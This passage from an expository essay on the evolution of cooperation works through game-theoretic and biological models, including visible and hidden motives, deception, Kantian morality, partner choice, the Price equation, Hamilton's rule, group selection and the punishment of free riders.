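| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2.63 | 4.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A conditional cooperator does as well against selfish agents as selfish agents do against each other, and much better against other conditional cooperators. Selfishness therefore isn't even neutrally stable. Selfish agents do worse because their partners know they would defect. A weight of only 0.15 on the partner's payoff is enough to make an agent's cooperation credible.

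Conditional cooperators don't last either. An unconditional cooperator among them earns 4.5, while they earn 2.63 from each other, so unconditional cooperation spreads. With these payoffs, a rare selfish agent earns more than the population average once unconditional cooperators exceed 13/15 (about 87%) of the population. Selfish agents then take over until conditional cooperators can invade again. Salahshour and Couzin found such cycles in simulated populations of 10,000 that started entirely selfish. Unconditional cooperators can also spread among tit-for-tat players, but only by drift, whereas here selection favours them. The results were similar when agents with two equilibria to choose from picked the better one instead of randomising.

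Conditional cooperators exist only if (T − R)/(T − S) is the lower threshold, meaning that defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, this requires R to be above 4. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 20, 11, 5 and 0, (T − R)/(T − S) is 0.45 and the other threshold is 0.25, so the type between them is the conditional defector. Salahshour and Couzin found that conditional defectors don't evolve in such games and ordinary defectors dominate.

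The donation game lies on the border. With T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, both thresholds equal c/(b + c), so no conditional type exists. If b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with d above 1/4 helps everyone and an agent with d below 1/4 helps no one. Helping lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b whatever the partner does, so an agent with a fixed concern for others has no reason to be selective. Unconditional helpers then lose to defectors, as they do when agents have no motives. To cooperate selectively in the donation game, an agent's concern must depend on the partner. For instance, it might care only about those who care about it.

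### When partners can see motives

Agents in this model know each other's d before they act. If they didn't, they would treat a selfish agent like everybody else, and it could exploit them. In a population of cooperators with the payoffs above, it would earn 5 while the others earned 4.5.

In Robert Frank's 1987 model, agents do well if they can commit themselves to cooperating and can recognise others who have done so. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that if agents meet at random and motives are completely hidden, stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Otherwise, an entrant that maximised its material payoff would do better than the residents, as *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) explains. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

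When motives are fully visible, however, Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that only efficient outcomes can be stable, though efficiency doesn't guarantee stability. Their argument relies on what game theorists call a secret handshake. If residents are stuck with a poor outcome, mutants can enter that act like residents when they meet residents but do something better when they meet each other. These mutants do as well as residents in most meetings and better in the rest.

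So hidden motives favour selfishness, but not necessarily defection. If agents meet repeatedly, two agents playing tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so selfish agents can cooperate without knowing each other's motives. Visible motives matter most where repetition and reputation give selfish agents no reason to cooperate.

Most real cases lie between the extremes. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya let each agent see its partner's motives with probability p and otherwise know only how common each motive is. According to Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, their conclusions about what stability requires still hold when p is close to 0 or close to 1. But a Nash equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be stable, even when p is tiny. Tu and Juang, who draw the players from separate populations, give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is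 unstable at any positive p.

This can happen, for example, in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose a mutant cooperates only when it sees that its partner is another mutant. Against residents it defects and earns 0, as they do. When two mutants meet, each cooperates with probability p, so each earns 2p on average. If p = 0.01 and mutants make up 1% of the population, their advantage is 0.0002 per meeting. That is enough for them to invade an infinite population, but in a small one drift would easily outweigh it.

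The reliability of the signal about a partner's motives matters more for an invasion than its frequency. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching) is stable, however often agents receive the signal. Suppose the mutants now receive a signal in every meeting, but recognise their own kind only 60% of the time and mistake residents for their own kind 40% of the time. At 1% of the population, they lose about 0.38 per meeting because almost all their help goes to residents.

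Cooperative motives can also spread when agents can't see each other's motives, if agents that have them happen to meet. In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013) placed agents on a grid where each interacted with its immediate neighbours and gave some weight to their average payoff. The same two thresholds apply, but agents responded only to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. The simulations started with selfish defectors, and most mutations made offspring more selfish than their parents. Even so, concern for others eventually spread, often suddenly, as long as offspring settled close to their parents. A single unconditional cooperator born among conditional ones could set off a cascade of cooperation. When offspring settled at random, selfishness prevailed. Salahshour and Couzin, whose agents do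 know each other's motives, found that placing the agents on a grid made little difference.

### The cost of faking a motive

Agents can gain by faking the motives that others see. An agent that looked caring but defected would be treated as a cooperator without making the sacrifices that cooperation requires. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have objected that economists can't simply assume that signals are honest, because facial expressions and other signs of emotion, and their connection to what someone feels, also evolved.

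*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) therefore lets the ability to deceive evolve along with motives. Each agent has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver knows its partner's motives and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If neither deceives the other, they see each other's motives and play a Nash equilibrium.

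This gives deceivers a great deal of power, yet in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable. If agents can punish a partner by holding it below the efficient payoff, an efficient outcome can be stable if and only if the deviation gain is no larger than the effective cost of deception. The deviation gain is what an agent gains by secretly departing from the efficient action. The effective cost of deception is the smallest value, among the higher cognitive levels, of a level's cost divided by the probability that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level.

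In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and R = 4.5, the deviation gain is 0.5. Suppose the only useful increase in sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 and deceives ordinary agents half the time. The effective cost is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which exceeds the deviation gain, so cooperation can be stable, and no agent in the stable population becomes more sophisticated. If the same increase deceives ordinary agents three quarters of the time, the effective cost falls to 0.4 and cooperation is no longer stable. Defection isn't stable either, because mutants of the same level can still recognise each other and cooperate among themselves, so no population is stable.

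Among intelligent agents, cooperation is therefore safe from deceivers only while deception takes a lot of effort relative to what it gains. Anything that makes lying easier or more convincing brings cooperation closer to the point where it is no longer safe. The model also depends heavily on the assumption, which Heller and Mohlin call critical, that agents of equal sophistication see each other's motives perfectly. If equally matched agents could fool each other, the handshake that rules out inefficient outcomes would be much less reliable.

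Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation can be stable among agents whose motive involves no concern for others. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent with this motive strictly prefers to defect against a defector and is indifferent between its two options when its partner cooperates. It gives no weight to its partner's payoff, but it isn't selfish either, since a selfish agent would strictly prefer to exploit a cooperator. These preferences protect the population because its members are willing to punish defectors and have no wish to exploit cooperators.

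### Acting as if everyone did the same

When agents can't see each other's motives, selfishness wins only if they meet at random. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Alger and Weibull study the case where motives are still hidden but agents are more likely than chance to meet others with the same motive. They find that the stable motive is then a mixture of selfishness and a form of morality modelled on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only in ways one could want everyone to act.

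With π(x, y) again standing for the material payoff from playing x against y, an agent with a degree of morality k chooses x to maximise

(1 − k) π(x, y) + k π(x, x).

The first term is the payoff the agent actually gets. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. A selfish agent has k = 0, and a fully Kantian one has k = 1.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment, r, which is a resident's probability of meeting a resident minus a rare mutant's. A rare mutant meets its own kind with probability r and a resident with probability 1 − r. If it plays x while residents play y, it earns (1 − r) π(x, y) + r π(x, x) on average, which is what an agent with k = r maximises. Residents with k = r therefore already do what would be most profitable for a rare mutant, so a mutant that does anything else can't earn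 more than they do. Mutants that behave just like the residents can still spread by chance.

In the donation game, a Kantian agent acts as though a share k of the benefit b would come back to it, so it helps if k is above c/b, where c is the cost of helping. At the stable degree of morality, agents therefore cooperate if assortment is above c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. Tit-for-tat needs a continuation probability of the same size. In both cases, c/b is the minimum share of the benefit that must return to the agent itself or to others with the same disposition.

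Other games allow partial cooperation. An example in the working paper, Alger and Weibull (2012), is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. In this game, agents never cooperate if k is 0.25 or less and always cooperate if k is at least 2/3. Between those values, they cooperate some of the time, and more often as k increases.

Selfishness survives in this theory only if assortment is zero or if agents' payoffs don't depend on one another. Because relatives interact with each other, as do people from the same place, school or religion, Alger and Weibull expect some morality in many settings. But they treat assortment as given, so the theory predicts agents' degree of morality only once something else has determined who meets whom.

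A Kantian agent asks what it would earn if everyone acted as it does, and it may therefore cooperate at a material loss. In the donation game it would keep helping a known defector, which an agent that cared only about its actual payoff would never do. Yet Kantian motives are not selfless in the sense of giving weight to another agent's payoff for its own sake, since the partner's payoff doesn't appear in the formula. So evolved agents can give up something for a partner without being either selfish or altruistic.

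### Learning with a single partner

In most of these models, agents go straight to an equilibrium. Real agents often have to find one by trial and error, and what they're trying to achieve affects where they end up. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021) simulated pairs of learners in a repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learner started with random probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. It then repeatedly considered a small change to its strategy and adopted the change if it better served the learner's objective.

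A selfish learner adopted any change that raised its own payoff. By the folk theorem, selfish agents can cooperate in a game like this, but two selfish learners ended up doing so in only about 6% of runs. In most of the others, they defected against each other. If both began as constant defectors, they never stopped defecting, because no small change by either one alone would raise its own payoff.

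The alternative was a learner that pursued both efficiency and fairness. It mostly tried to narrow the gap when one player was earning much more than the other, and to raise the total when their payoffs were similar. One such learner was enough to produce cooperation in most runs, even with a selfish partner. From mutual defection, where payoffs are equal but low, it starts cooperating occasionally to raise the total. When its partner takes advantage, it cooperates more selectively to keep payoffs fair. The partner's payoff then depends increasingly on cooperating in return, so the selfish learner learns to cooperate.

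Concern for both efficiency and fairness was necessary. Learners who cared only about efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally, and their selfish partners exploited them. Learners who cared only about fairness achieved equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness did little better than selfishness alone.

The selfish partner in these simulations doesn't need to know the other's motives, since it responds only to how its own payoff changes. Repetition thus partly serves the purpose that observability serves in a one-shot game, but it takes time. McAvoy and colleagues let the two learning rules compete, with rules that earned more becoming more common. If learners had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies before selection acted on the rules, selfish learning won, because the fairness-minded rule brought losses early and benefits only later. After about 60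 chances, the fairness-minded rule could take over from an initial share of 0.1%. In between, whichever rule was already common had the advantage. Selfish learning therefore wins if learning rules evolve about as fast as the strategies they produce.

Only two learning rules competed in the simulations, and the selfish one took every immediate gain without considering how its partner would adapt. A selfish agent intelligent enough to foresee its partner's learning could behave like the fairness-minded learner to increase its own payoff. The simulations are therefore better evidence against short-sighted learning than against selfish motives. The fairness-minded rule also had no advantage in some games where selfish learners already achieve the highest total payoff, even when one of them gets most of it.

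McAvoy and colleagues then turned to an earlier experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing it was one. Some faced an extortionate program and others a generous one. People earned the most money against either kind by cooperating in every round. They cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, those facing the most generous program cooperated 85.4% of the time, but those facing the most extortionate one only 33.3%.

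Purely selfish learners should have learned to cooperate with both programs, so McAvoy and colleagues conclude that people also care about fairness. The difference disappeared when the experimenters told people that they were playing against a computer, which fits this explanation but also fits a more strategic one. Someone who believes that a human is exploiting them may hold out in the hope that the other person will give in, which is pointless against a fixed program. The experiment does rule out the explanation that people were simply chasing payoffs. If the motive was fairness, it wasn't selfless, because people gave up money in a way that left their partner worse off too.

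### Choosing partners

In most of these models, agents have to play with whoever they meet, but in Wang and Wu's model they choose their partners. A matching is stable if no two agents would both rather be paired with each other than with their current partners. Each pair can agree on a plan, including a coin flip to decide who takes which role, but only if both would want to stick to it. Wang and Wu call a motive evolutionarily dominant if agents who have it earn at least as much as agents with any rival motive in every stable matching, whether the motive is rare or common.

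They first assume that motives are visible. A selfish motive is then dominant if the game has an efficient equilibrium in material payoffs, and loses to some rival if it doesn't. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total, selfish agents can't sustain cooperation, so selfishness loses. But suppose the game is a whole relationship, in which agents choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, with b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each, which is both efficient and an equilibrium. Selfish agents who can choose their partners will therefore end up cooperating, since two agents stuck in defection with other partners would leave and pair up with each other. Partner choice thus explains how selfish agents get to the good equilibrium instead of a bad one, which the folk theorem leaves open.

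Caring equally about both payoffs has the opposite weakness. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, each agent can insist or give way. If both insist, each earns 3. If one gives way, it earns 2 and the other earns 8. Insisting always earns more, so selfish agents get 3 each, although they could average 5 by flipping a coin for who gives way. Agents who care equally about both payoffs reach a total of 10, but they don't mind who gets the 8, so a rival paired with one of them can always take it.

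That weakness appears only when the efficient outcome gives the partners unequal payoffs. When the payoffs are equal, as they are under mutual cooperation in the donation game, agents who care about the total are dominant too. So a plainly selfless motive can survive in the donation game if motives are visible and agents choose their partners freely, but not if agents meet at random.

Wang and Wu identify two motives that are dominant in every game of this kind as long as motives are visible. A "morally constrained selfish" agent wants as much as it can get for itself, but values an outcome only if it is efficient for the pair. A "parochial efficient" agent values the pair's total payoff if its partner has the same motive, and values nothing otherwise. Every fixed mixture of selfishness and concern for the partner, such as the one set by the weight d in Salahshour and Couzin's model, loses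 to some rival in at least one game.

Only the parochial motive keeps its advantage in every game when motives are hidden. Suppose that efficient play pays one partner 4 and the other 2, and that a morally constrained selfish agent always gets the 2. It could leave and propose taking turns to a new partner, which would give each of them an average of 3. But the candidates look alike, and some may accept the proposal and then insist on the better role every time, in which case it would expect only 1. If fewer than half of the candidates share its motive, it does better by staying with its current partner. A parochial agent in the same position values its current match at zero, so any chance of meeting its own kind makes leaving worthwhile, whatever the others might do. Parochial agents keep leaving until they are with partners who act efficiently, so a rival can't profit from them on average.

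This result and the earlier one, that hidden motives favour selfishness, assume different things about how agents meet. When matching is random, selfish agents are sometimes paired with cooperators. When agents choose their partners, their choices and agreements can reveal something about their motives. In a stable matching, everyone's beliefs take this information into account, and an agent that would break an agreement can't remain in a group whose members rely on that agreement. Wang and Wu describe where such sorting could end, but not how a population gets there or how many cheats profit on the way. Agents in the model also lose nothing by changing partners. And since a dominant motive only has to do as well as its rivals, others that do equally well can still drift into the population.

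A parochial agent is selfless towards its own kind, if selflessness means giving weight to another's payoff for its own sake. It values the payoff of a partner of its own kind exactly as much as its own and wants nothing in return. It would willingly take 2 so that its partner could have 8. Wang and Wu nevertheless describe parochialism as "a form of group-level selfishness", because the agent gets no utility from dealing with anyone else. Both descriptions fit what the agent wants. The motive survives such generosity because whatever one agent gives up goes to another that shares the motive.

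Cooperation within a parochial kind is therefore cooperation among agents who care about each other. Parochial agents' dealings with outsiders come closer to the case of agents who are indifferent to each other. A parochial agent paired with an outsider doesn't care about the outsider's payoff, or even its own, so it has no reason to cooperate or to refrain from doing harm. This wouldn't matter if two parochial kinds could avoid each other, but if they had to share a river or a market, they would need some other reason to cooperate.

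## Theory of groups and the free riders within them

Parochial and Kantian agents do well when they meet their own kind often enough. Agents with no particular motive can benefit in the same way if their groups differ in how many cooperators they contain. Cooperators can then become more common in the whole population even if they leave fewer offspring than free riders within every group.

### Losing in every group and gaining overall

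In a simple example, two groups have 100 agents each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. If p is the share of cooperators in a group, each cooperator leaves 5p offspring and each free rider leaves 1 + 5p. Everyone benefits equally from the group's cooperators, but cooperating reduces an agent's offspring by one.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
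| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Offspring per free rider | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 76% | 11% | 57% |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises overall, because most cooperators live in the first group, which has 420 offspring, and most free riders live in the second, which has only 180.

This gain is temporary if the groups never mix and re-form. If both keep growing at these rates, the cooperators' overall share peaks at about 64% in the third generation. By then nearly everyone lives in the first group, where free riders have been gaining all along. Cooperators fall below half of the population in the sixth generation and below 1% in the twelfth. If each group only has room for 100 agents, the first group's extra offspring have nowhere to live, and the cooperators' overall share immediately drops to about 44%.

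Mixing alone doesn't help either. If all the offspring settle at random in new groups of 100, nearly every group will have about 57% cooperators, and free riders will gain again. Something has to concentrate cooperators in some of the groups in every generation.

### The Price equation and Hamilton's rule

George Price published an equation in 1970 that can separate the two effects. Its two-level form, for groups of equal size, is

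w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(Wⱼ, pⱼ) + E(Wⱼ Δpⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of cooperators in group j, Wⱼ is the average number of offspring per member of that group, w̄ and p̄ are the averages for the whole population, and Δ is the change over one generation. The covariance measures how much groups with more cooperators outgrow the others. The last term averages the change in pⱼ within each group, giving more weight to groups with more offspring.

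In the example, Wⱼ is 4.2 in the first group and 1.8 in the second. The covariance is 0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16, so their sum is 0.20. Dividing by w̄ = 3 gives a rise of 0.067, from 50% to about 57%. Older arguments for group selection, which the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made popular in the 1960s, relied on the covariance and left out the within-group term. According to *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, microbiologists still often explain social traits this way.

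The same numbers lead to Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators, and the average free rider in one with 32%. The difference, 0.36, is the degree of assortment, r. Each cooperator produces a total benefit of b = 5 for its group at a cost of c = 1, so the average cooperator receives 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 more than the average free rider and pays 1 for it. In general, cooperation spreads if

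rb > c.

If agents form groups of n at random, r is only 1/n, because a cooperator's group has on average just one more cooperator than a free rider's. In groups of 100, rb would be 0.05, far below the cost. Among relatives, r is high because they tend to inherit the same disposition. *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation* (Henrich, 2003) gives the example of an altruist whose help goes to full siblings 80% of the time and otherwise to non-relatives, which makes r about 0.4.

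Henrich derives the rule from the Price equation and concludes that kinship, reciprocity and group selection all work to the extent that being an altruist predicts having altruistic partners. The stronger this link, the more a mutant can gain by exploiting it. Suppose a gene gives its bearers green beards and makes them help others with green beards. This works until a mutant grows the beard without helping. Families are harder to exploit because relatives share many cues, which a mutant would have to fake at the same time.

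Whether Hamilton's rule always holds depends on how one measures b and c, as van Veelen explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018). If researchers estimate them by regression, the rule always holds. But if the effects of helping don't add up linearly, the estimates can change as cooperators become more common, so the rule may hold now without predicting what happens later. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) therefore adds terms for such effects. When helping has both a linear and a quadratic effect, the rule becomes b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ > c, with a separate b and r for each effect (*Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on the 2025 paper).

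### Selection between groups

In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak worked out when selection between groups can outweigh selection within them. In their model, a helper gives up an amount c, and the other members of its group share a benefit b. Agents reproduce one at a time, and free riders do so more often than helpers in the same group. When a group grows beyond N members, it splits in two with probability q, and one group in the population dies out to make room. If the group doesn't split, it loses a random member. Each newborn moves to another group with probability λ.

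Suppose that selection is weak, splitting and migration are rare, and there are many large groups. If m is the number of groups, a single helper is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant if

b/c > 1 + N/m + λ/q.

With 2,000 agents in 100 groups of 20 and no migration, b/c has to exceed 1.2 for selection to favour helping. With 20 groups of 100, it has to exceed about 6. If b/c is 3, selection favours helping in the smaller groups as long as migration is less than 1.8 times as likely as splitting. Selection between groups therefore works best when there are many small groups that exchange few members. Groups must also be able to reproduce and go extinct, a requirement that *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) traces to Maynard Smith.

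This is a different standard from being an ESS. The formula compares a mutant's chance of taking over the population with the chance it would have by luck alone, and free riders can still enter a population of helpers and sometimes take it over.

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process, but Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived the same condition from kin selection theory in *Group selection and kin selection*. Selection within a group always works against the first helper, so its descendants can take over the group only by chance. Groups split and exchange members so rarely that the helper's descendants have either taken over or died out before either event occurs. By then everyone in a group descends from one ancestor, and relatedness (r) between groupmates is 1. Groups of helpers then outgrow the rest because their members are all relatives helping each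 other.

Lehmann and colleagues also explain why competition between whole groups matters. If neighbours compete for the same places, an agent that helps one relative have more offspring leaves less room for the offspring of others. In some simple models, this completely cancels the benefit of helping. The same effect occurs in the two groups limited to 100 members.

Defenders of group selection can accept the algebra and still disagree about what causes the change. Martins and Nomura (2026) reviewed 94 studies in *Beyond formal equivalence* and argue that two models can be mathematically interchangeable without giving the same causal explanation. The Price equation alone can't identify the cause. Suppose fast runners leave two offspring and slow runners one, whoever they live with. Groups with more fast runners will outgrow the others, so the covariance is positive, even though living in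 groups doesn't affect how many offspring anyone has. Martins and Nomura also trace part of the dispute to people asking different questions. Some ask whether differences between groups affect which traits spread, and others ask whether groups themselves have adaptations.

Kin-selection and group-selection models give the same predictions about whether cooperation spreads under the same assumptions, but the choice between them affects which acts count as selfless. Kin-selection theorists usually compare a cooperator's lifetime offspring with the number it would have left by not cooperating. In a group of 100 with the payoffs above, a cooperator gets back 0.05 of the benefit it produces, for a net loss of 0.95, so by this comparison its act is biological altruism. Some group-selection theorists, following the biologist David Sloan Wilson, instead compare cooperators with the free riders in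 their own group.

The two definitions classify cooperation differently in small groups. In a group of four with the same payoffs, a cooperator gets back 5/4 = 1.25, a net gain of 0.25, but each free rider in the group still leaves one more offspring than the cooperator does. This is a weak form of altruism under Wilson's definition and mutual benefit under the other. A selfish agent would cooperate in the group of four but not in the group of 100. Selection between groups can maintain cooperation in large groups, but only if their members don't act on this selfish calculation, whether out of habit, a Kantian motive or concern for others.

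### Reciprocity in larger groups

Repeated dealings give selfish agents a reason to cooperate in pairs, but a weaker one in groups. An agent that stops helping a defecting partner harms only that partner, whereas one that stops contributing to a common pot harms everyone in the group, including those who contributed. In the four-player game with the doubled pot, if the three contributors stop, the free rider's payoff falls from 25 to 10, but theirs also falls, from 15 to 10.

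In Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 model, agents form groups at random, and reciprocators contribute if enough of the others did so in the last round. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, explain that such a rule is stable only if it requires every other member to have contributed. Any more tolerant rule lets one free rider keep taking the benefit without losing anyone's cooperation.

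The strict rule is easy to maintain if nobody makes mistakes. In the game with the doubled pot, it keeps out a lone free rider if the continuation probability is above 1/3 in groups of four, or above about 1/2 in very large groups. But a single lapse ends cooperation for everyone. If each member fails to contribute 1% of the time, at least one member lapses in about 10% of rounds in a group of ten and 63% in a group of 100.

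Strict reciprocity is also very hard to start, because it benefits reciprocators only in a group where everyone reciprocates. If 10% of the population are reciprocators, a reciprocator paired at random has a 10% chance of meeting another, but in a random group of ten, the chance that the other nine are all reciprocators is one in a billion.

Citing that analysis, Henrich and Boyd (2001) conclude that selection won't favour reciprocity in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related. They consider cooperation virtually impossible to sustain with reciprocity and kinship alone in groups of 100 or 1,000. Relatedness tends to fall as groups grow, although an insect colony can expand to thousands of workers and stay closely related if only one or a few queens reproduce.

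Even for pairs, the theory may predict more reciprocity than is observed. A little relatedness is enough to get pairwise reciprocity started, but Boyd and colleagues (2014) note that this should apply to many vertebrates that live in groups, and reciprocity is very rare among them.

Reputation could help because it lets agents refuse help to a free rider without refusing it to the whole group. In the model by Pal and colleagues, reputation becomes more effective as the population grows, because everyone watches every interaction and the error rate stays the same. Powers and Lehmann consider this unrealistic. They cite simulations in which only ten randomly chosen members saw each interaction, and helping was stable in groups of 20 but rare in groups of 100. Gossip can inform more members, but longer chains introduce more errors, and gossips can lie. When many agents work on something together,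 even perfect information is of limited use, since each can respond only to the others' overall record. Punishing free riders individually would spare the contributors, but some agents would have to give up part of their own payoff to do it.

### Free riders who persist without taking over

In some games, free riders do well only while they are rare. Suppose a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Clearing it is worth 3 points to each driver. The work takes 1 point from a driver who shovels alone, or half a point from each if both shovel. If both shovel, each ends up with 2.5. If only one does, the shoveller gets 2 and the free rider gets 3. If neither does, both get 0.

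Let x be the share of cooperators. With random partners,

- cooperators earn 2.5x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 0.5x,
- defectors earn 3x.

These are equal when x = 0.8, so a fifth of the population defects at equilibrium. Defectors earn more than cooperators when there are fewer of them than this, and less when there are more, so the population returns to this mixture after a disturbance. The average payoff is 2.4, slightly below the 2.5 that everyone would get if all cooperated. Unlike in the donation game, a larger benefit reduces the share of defectors, to about 5% when b is 10. Selfish agents will shovel because a driver who expects the other to stay in the car does better by clearing the road alone.

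Larger groups can have a similar equilibrium when the task needs a minimum number of cooperators. Suppose that in a group of five, three hunters are enough to catch an animal. Hunting lowers a hunter's payoff by 1, and a catch raises the payoff of all five members by 2. With exactly three hunters, each hunter nets 1 and would get 0 by quitting, since the hunt would fail. The two who stay behind get 2 each and would get only 1 by joining. The group's total payoff is 7 with these two free riders and 5 if everyone hunts, because the extra hunting is wasted effort.

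*Beneficial laggards* finds that selection within and between groups can produce stable mixtures of cooperators and free riders, including when the chance of success rises gradually with the number of cooperators. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* describes a two-level model in which the emergence of cheaters can be essential for cooperators to survive in the long run. Free riders are therefore not always a sign that cooperation is about to collapse.

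Free riders can also persist because they keep arriving from elsewhere. If a free rider joins 99 cooperators in one of the earlier groups of 100, it leaves 5.95 offspring while each cooperator leaves 4.95. If the group stays together and admits no one else, the free rider's descendants outnumber the cooperators after 23 generations. Cooperation can still survive in the population if new cooperative groups form faster than newcomers take over the old ones, which is why the ratio of migration to splitting appears in Traulsen and Nowak's condition.

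That condition assumes that migrants choose their new group at random, which intelligent agents would have no reason to do. In the original example, a free rider that moves from the second group to the first can expect about five offspring instead of two. Henrich points out that r can even become negative if egoists are better than altruists at getting into altruistic groups. Groups that can't control who joins are therefore in more danger from intelligent free riders than the formula implies.

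### When intelligence raises the returns

In the models so far, greater intelligence doesn't make cooperation more productive. In *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans* (2018), dos Santos and West argue that it may have done so among early humans. They hypothesise that cooperation began in small groups of relatives and then favoured greater intelligence, which made cooperation so productive that individuals benefited from it even among strangers.

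In the model, each member of a group of n can give up c to produce a benefit b that all n share equally. A member can also give up d to develop better cognition, which raises the value of its contribution to b + B. A contributor without this ability gets back b/n. If n = 15, b = 0.6 and c = 0.1, it gives up 0.1 and gets back only 0.04, so selection favours contributing only if relatedness within the group exceeds about 0.11, slightly below that of first cousins.

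Once cooperation is common, better cognition brings a net benefit if B is large enough. With B = 2.5 and d = 0.05, each contribution is worth 3.1 and returns about 0.21 to the contributor, twice what the contributor gives up, so a selfish agent would contribute even in a group of strangers. In simulations, dos Santos and West lowered relatedness to 0.01 halfway through. Cooperation continued where the gains from cognition were large enough, but defectors took over where cognition was absent and contributing was a net loss to the contributor.

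In this model, better cognition has no use until some agents cooperate, so a population of unrelated defectors stays as it is. Cooperation among selfish agents therefore depends on an earlier period in which cooperating benefited relatives, or on something else that started it.

With these numbers, contributing still leaves a member worse off when a group of strangers has more than 31 members. This limit rises to about 51 if intelligent cooperators make their contributions 65% more valuable by coordinating. The limit applies to goods that members have to divide, such as meat. It does not apply to knowledge of how to make a tool, which everyone can use in full however many others do.

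Smarter agents may also use their intelligence to take more than their share. In a variant of the model, intelligence's only effect is to let an agent take up to twice the ordinary share. With the same costs, this ability can spread among strangers once the population makes about 9% of its possible contributions. When everyone has it, nobody gets more than an equal share, but everyone still bears its cost, because anyone less intelligent would lose out. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, found a similar arms race in simulations with small neural networks, in which intelligent strategies selected for still more intelligence.

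In dos Santos and West's model, exploitation doesn't change the incentive to contribute, so cooperation survives a fall in relatedness only if cognition also makes contributions valuable enough. But the model compares nearly uniform populations with slightly different mutants, so it doesn't cover groups with a lasting gap in ability, where the less intelligent members might get so little of what they produce that they would do better to stop contributing.

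*Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) offers a rival explanation, that collaborative ability can evolve among unrelated individuals because groups compete. Dos Santos and West point out that intelligence doesn't change the dilemma in the same way in that model, so cooperation might not last if groups came into conflict less often.

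## Institutions enforced by selfish agents

An institution can change the payoff from contributing to a group when contributing would otherwise leave a selfish agent worse off. Kant argued in "Perpetual Peace" (1795) that even a race of devils could found a state, as long as they had understanding. These rational, selfish devils need general laws to survive, but each would secretly like to be exempt from them. Kant thought the solution was to set their selfish inclinations against each other until they behaved as if they had none, which would make each devil a good citizen without making him morally good.

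Suppose ten devils can each put 1 unit into a common pot, which is tripled and then split equally. If all contribute, each gets back 3, a profit of 2. But a unit returns only 0.3 to the devil who contributes it, a loss of 0.7, so none will contribute. If a law fines free riders, and the expected fine (the fine times the chance of paying it) is above 0.7, every devil contributes. If only one free rider in four is caught, the fine must be above 2.8. Every devil would vote for such a law, since each prefers a profit of 2 to a profit of 0.

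Kant is right up to this point, but someone has to impose the fines, and in this state that person would also be selfish.

### Who pays for the fines

Suppose the members punish free riders themselves, and each punisher can take 0.2 from a free rider by giving up 0.1. A member who faces at least four punishers will contribute, because it would lose at least 0.8 by free riding. If everyone is ready to punish, nobody free rides on purpose and punishers lose almost nothing. If each member forgets to contribute 1% of the time, a punisher loses an average of 9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.009 per round by punishing the other nine members.

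A second-order free rider, which contributes but leaves punishing to others, saves that 0.009. This tiny advantage lasts as long as there are enough punishers to keep everyone contributing, so second-order free riders slowly become more common. Eventually too few punishers are left to make ordinary free riding unprofitable, and contributions collapse. If nobody ever forgets, punishers and second-order free riders earn the same, but second-order free riders can still spread by drift, as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players.

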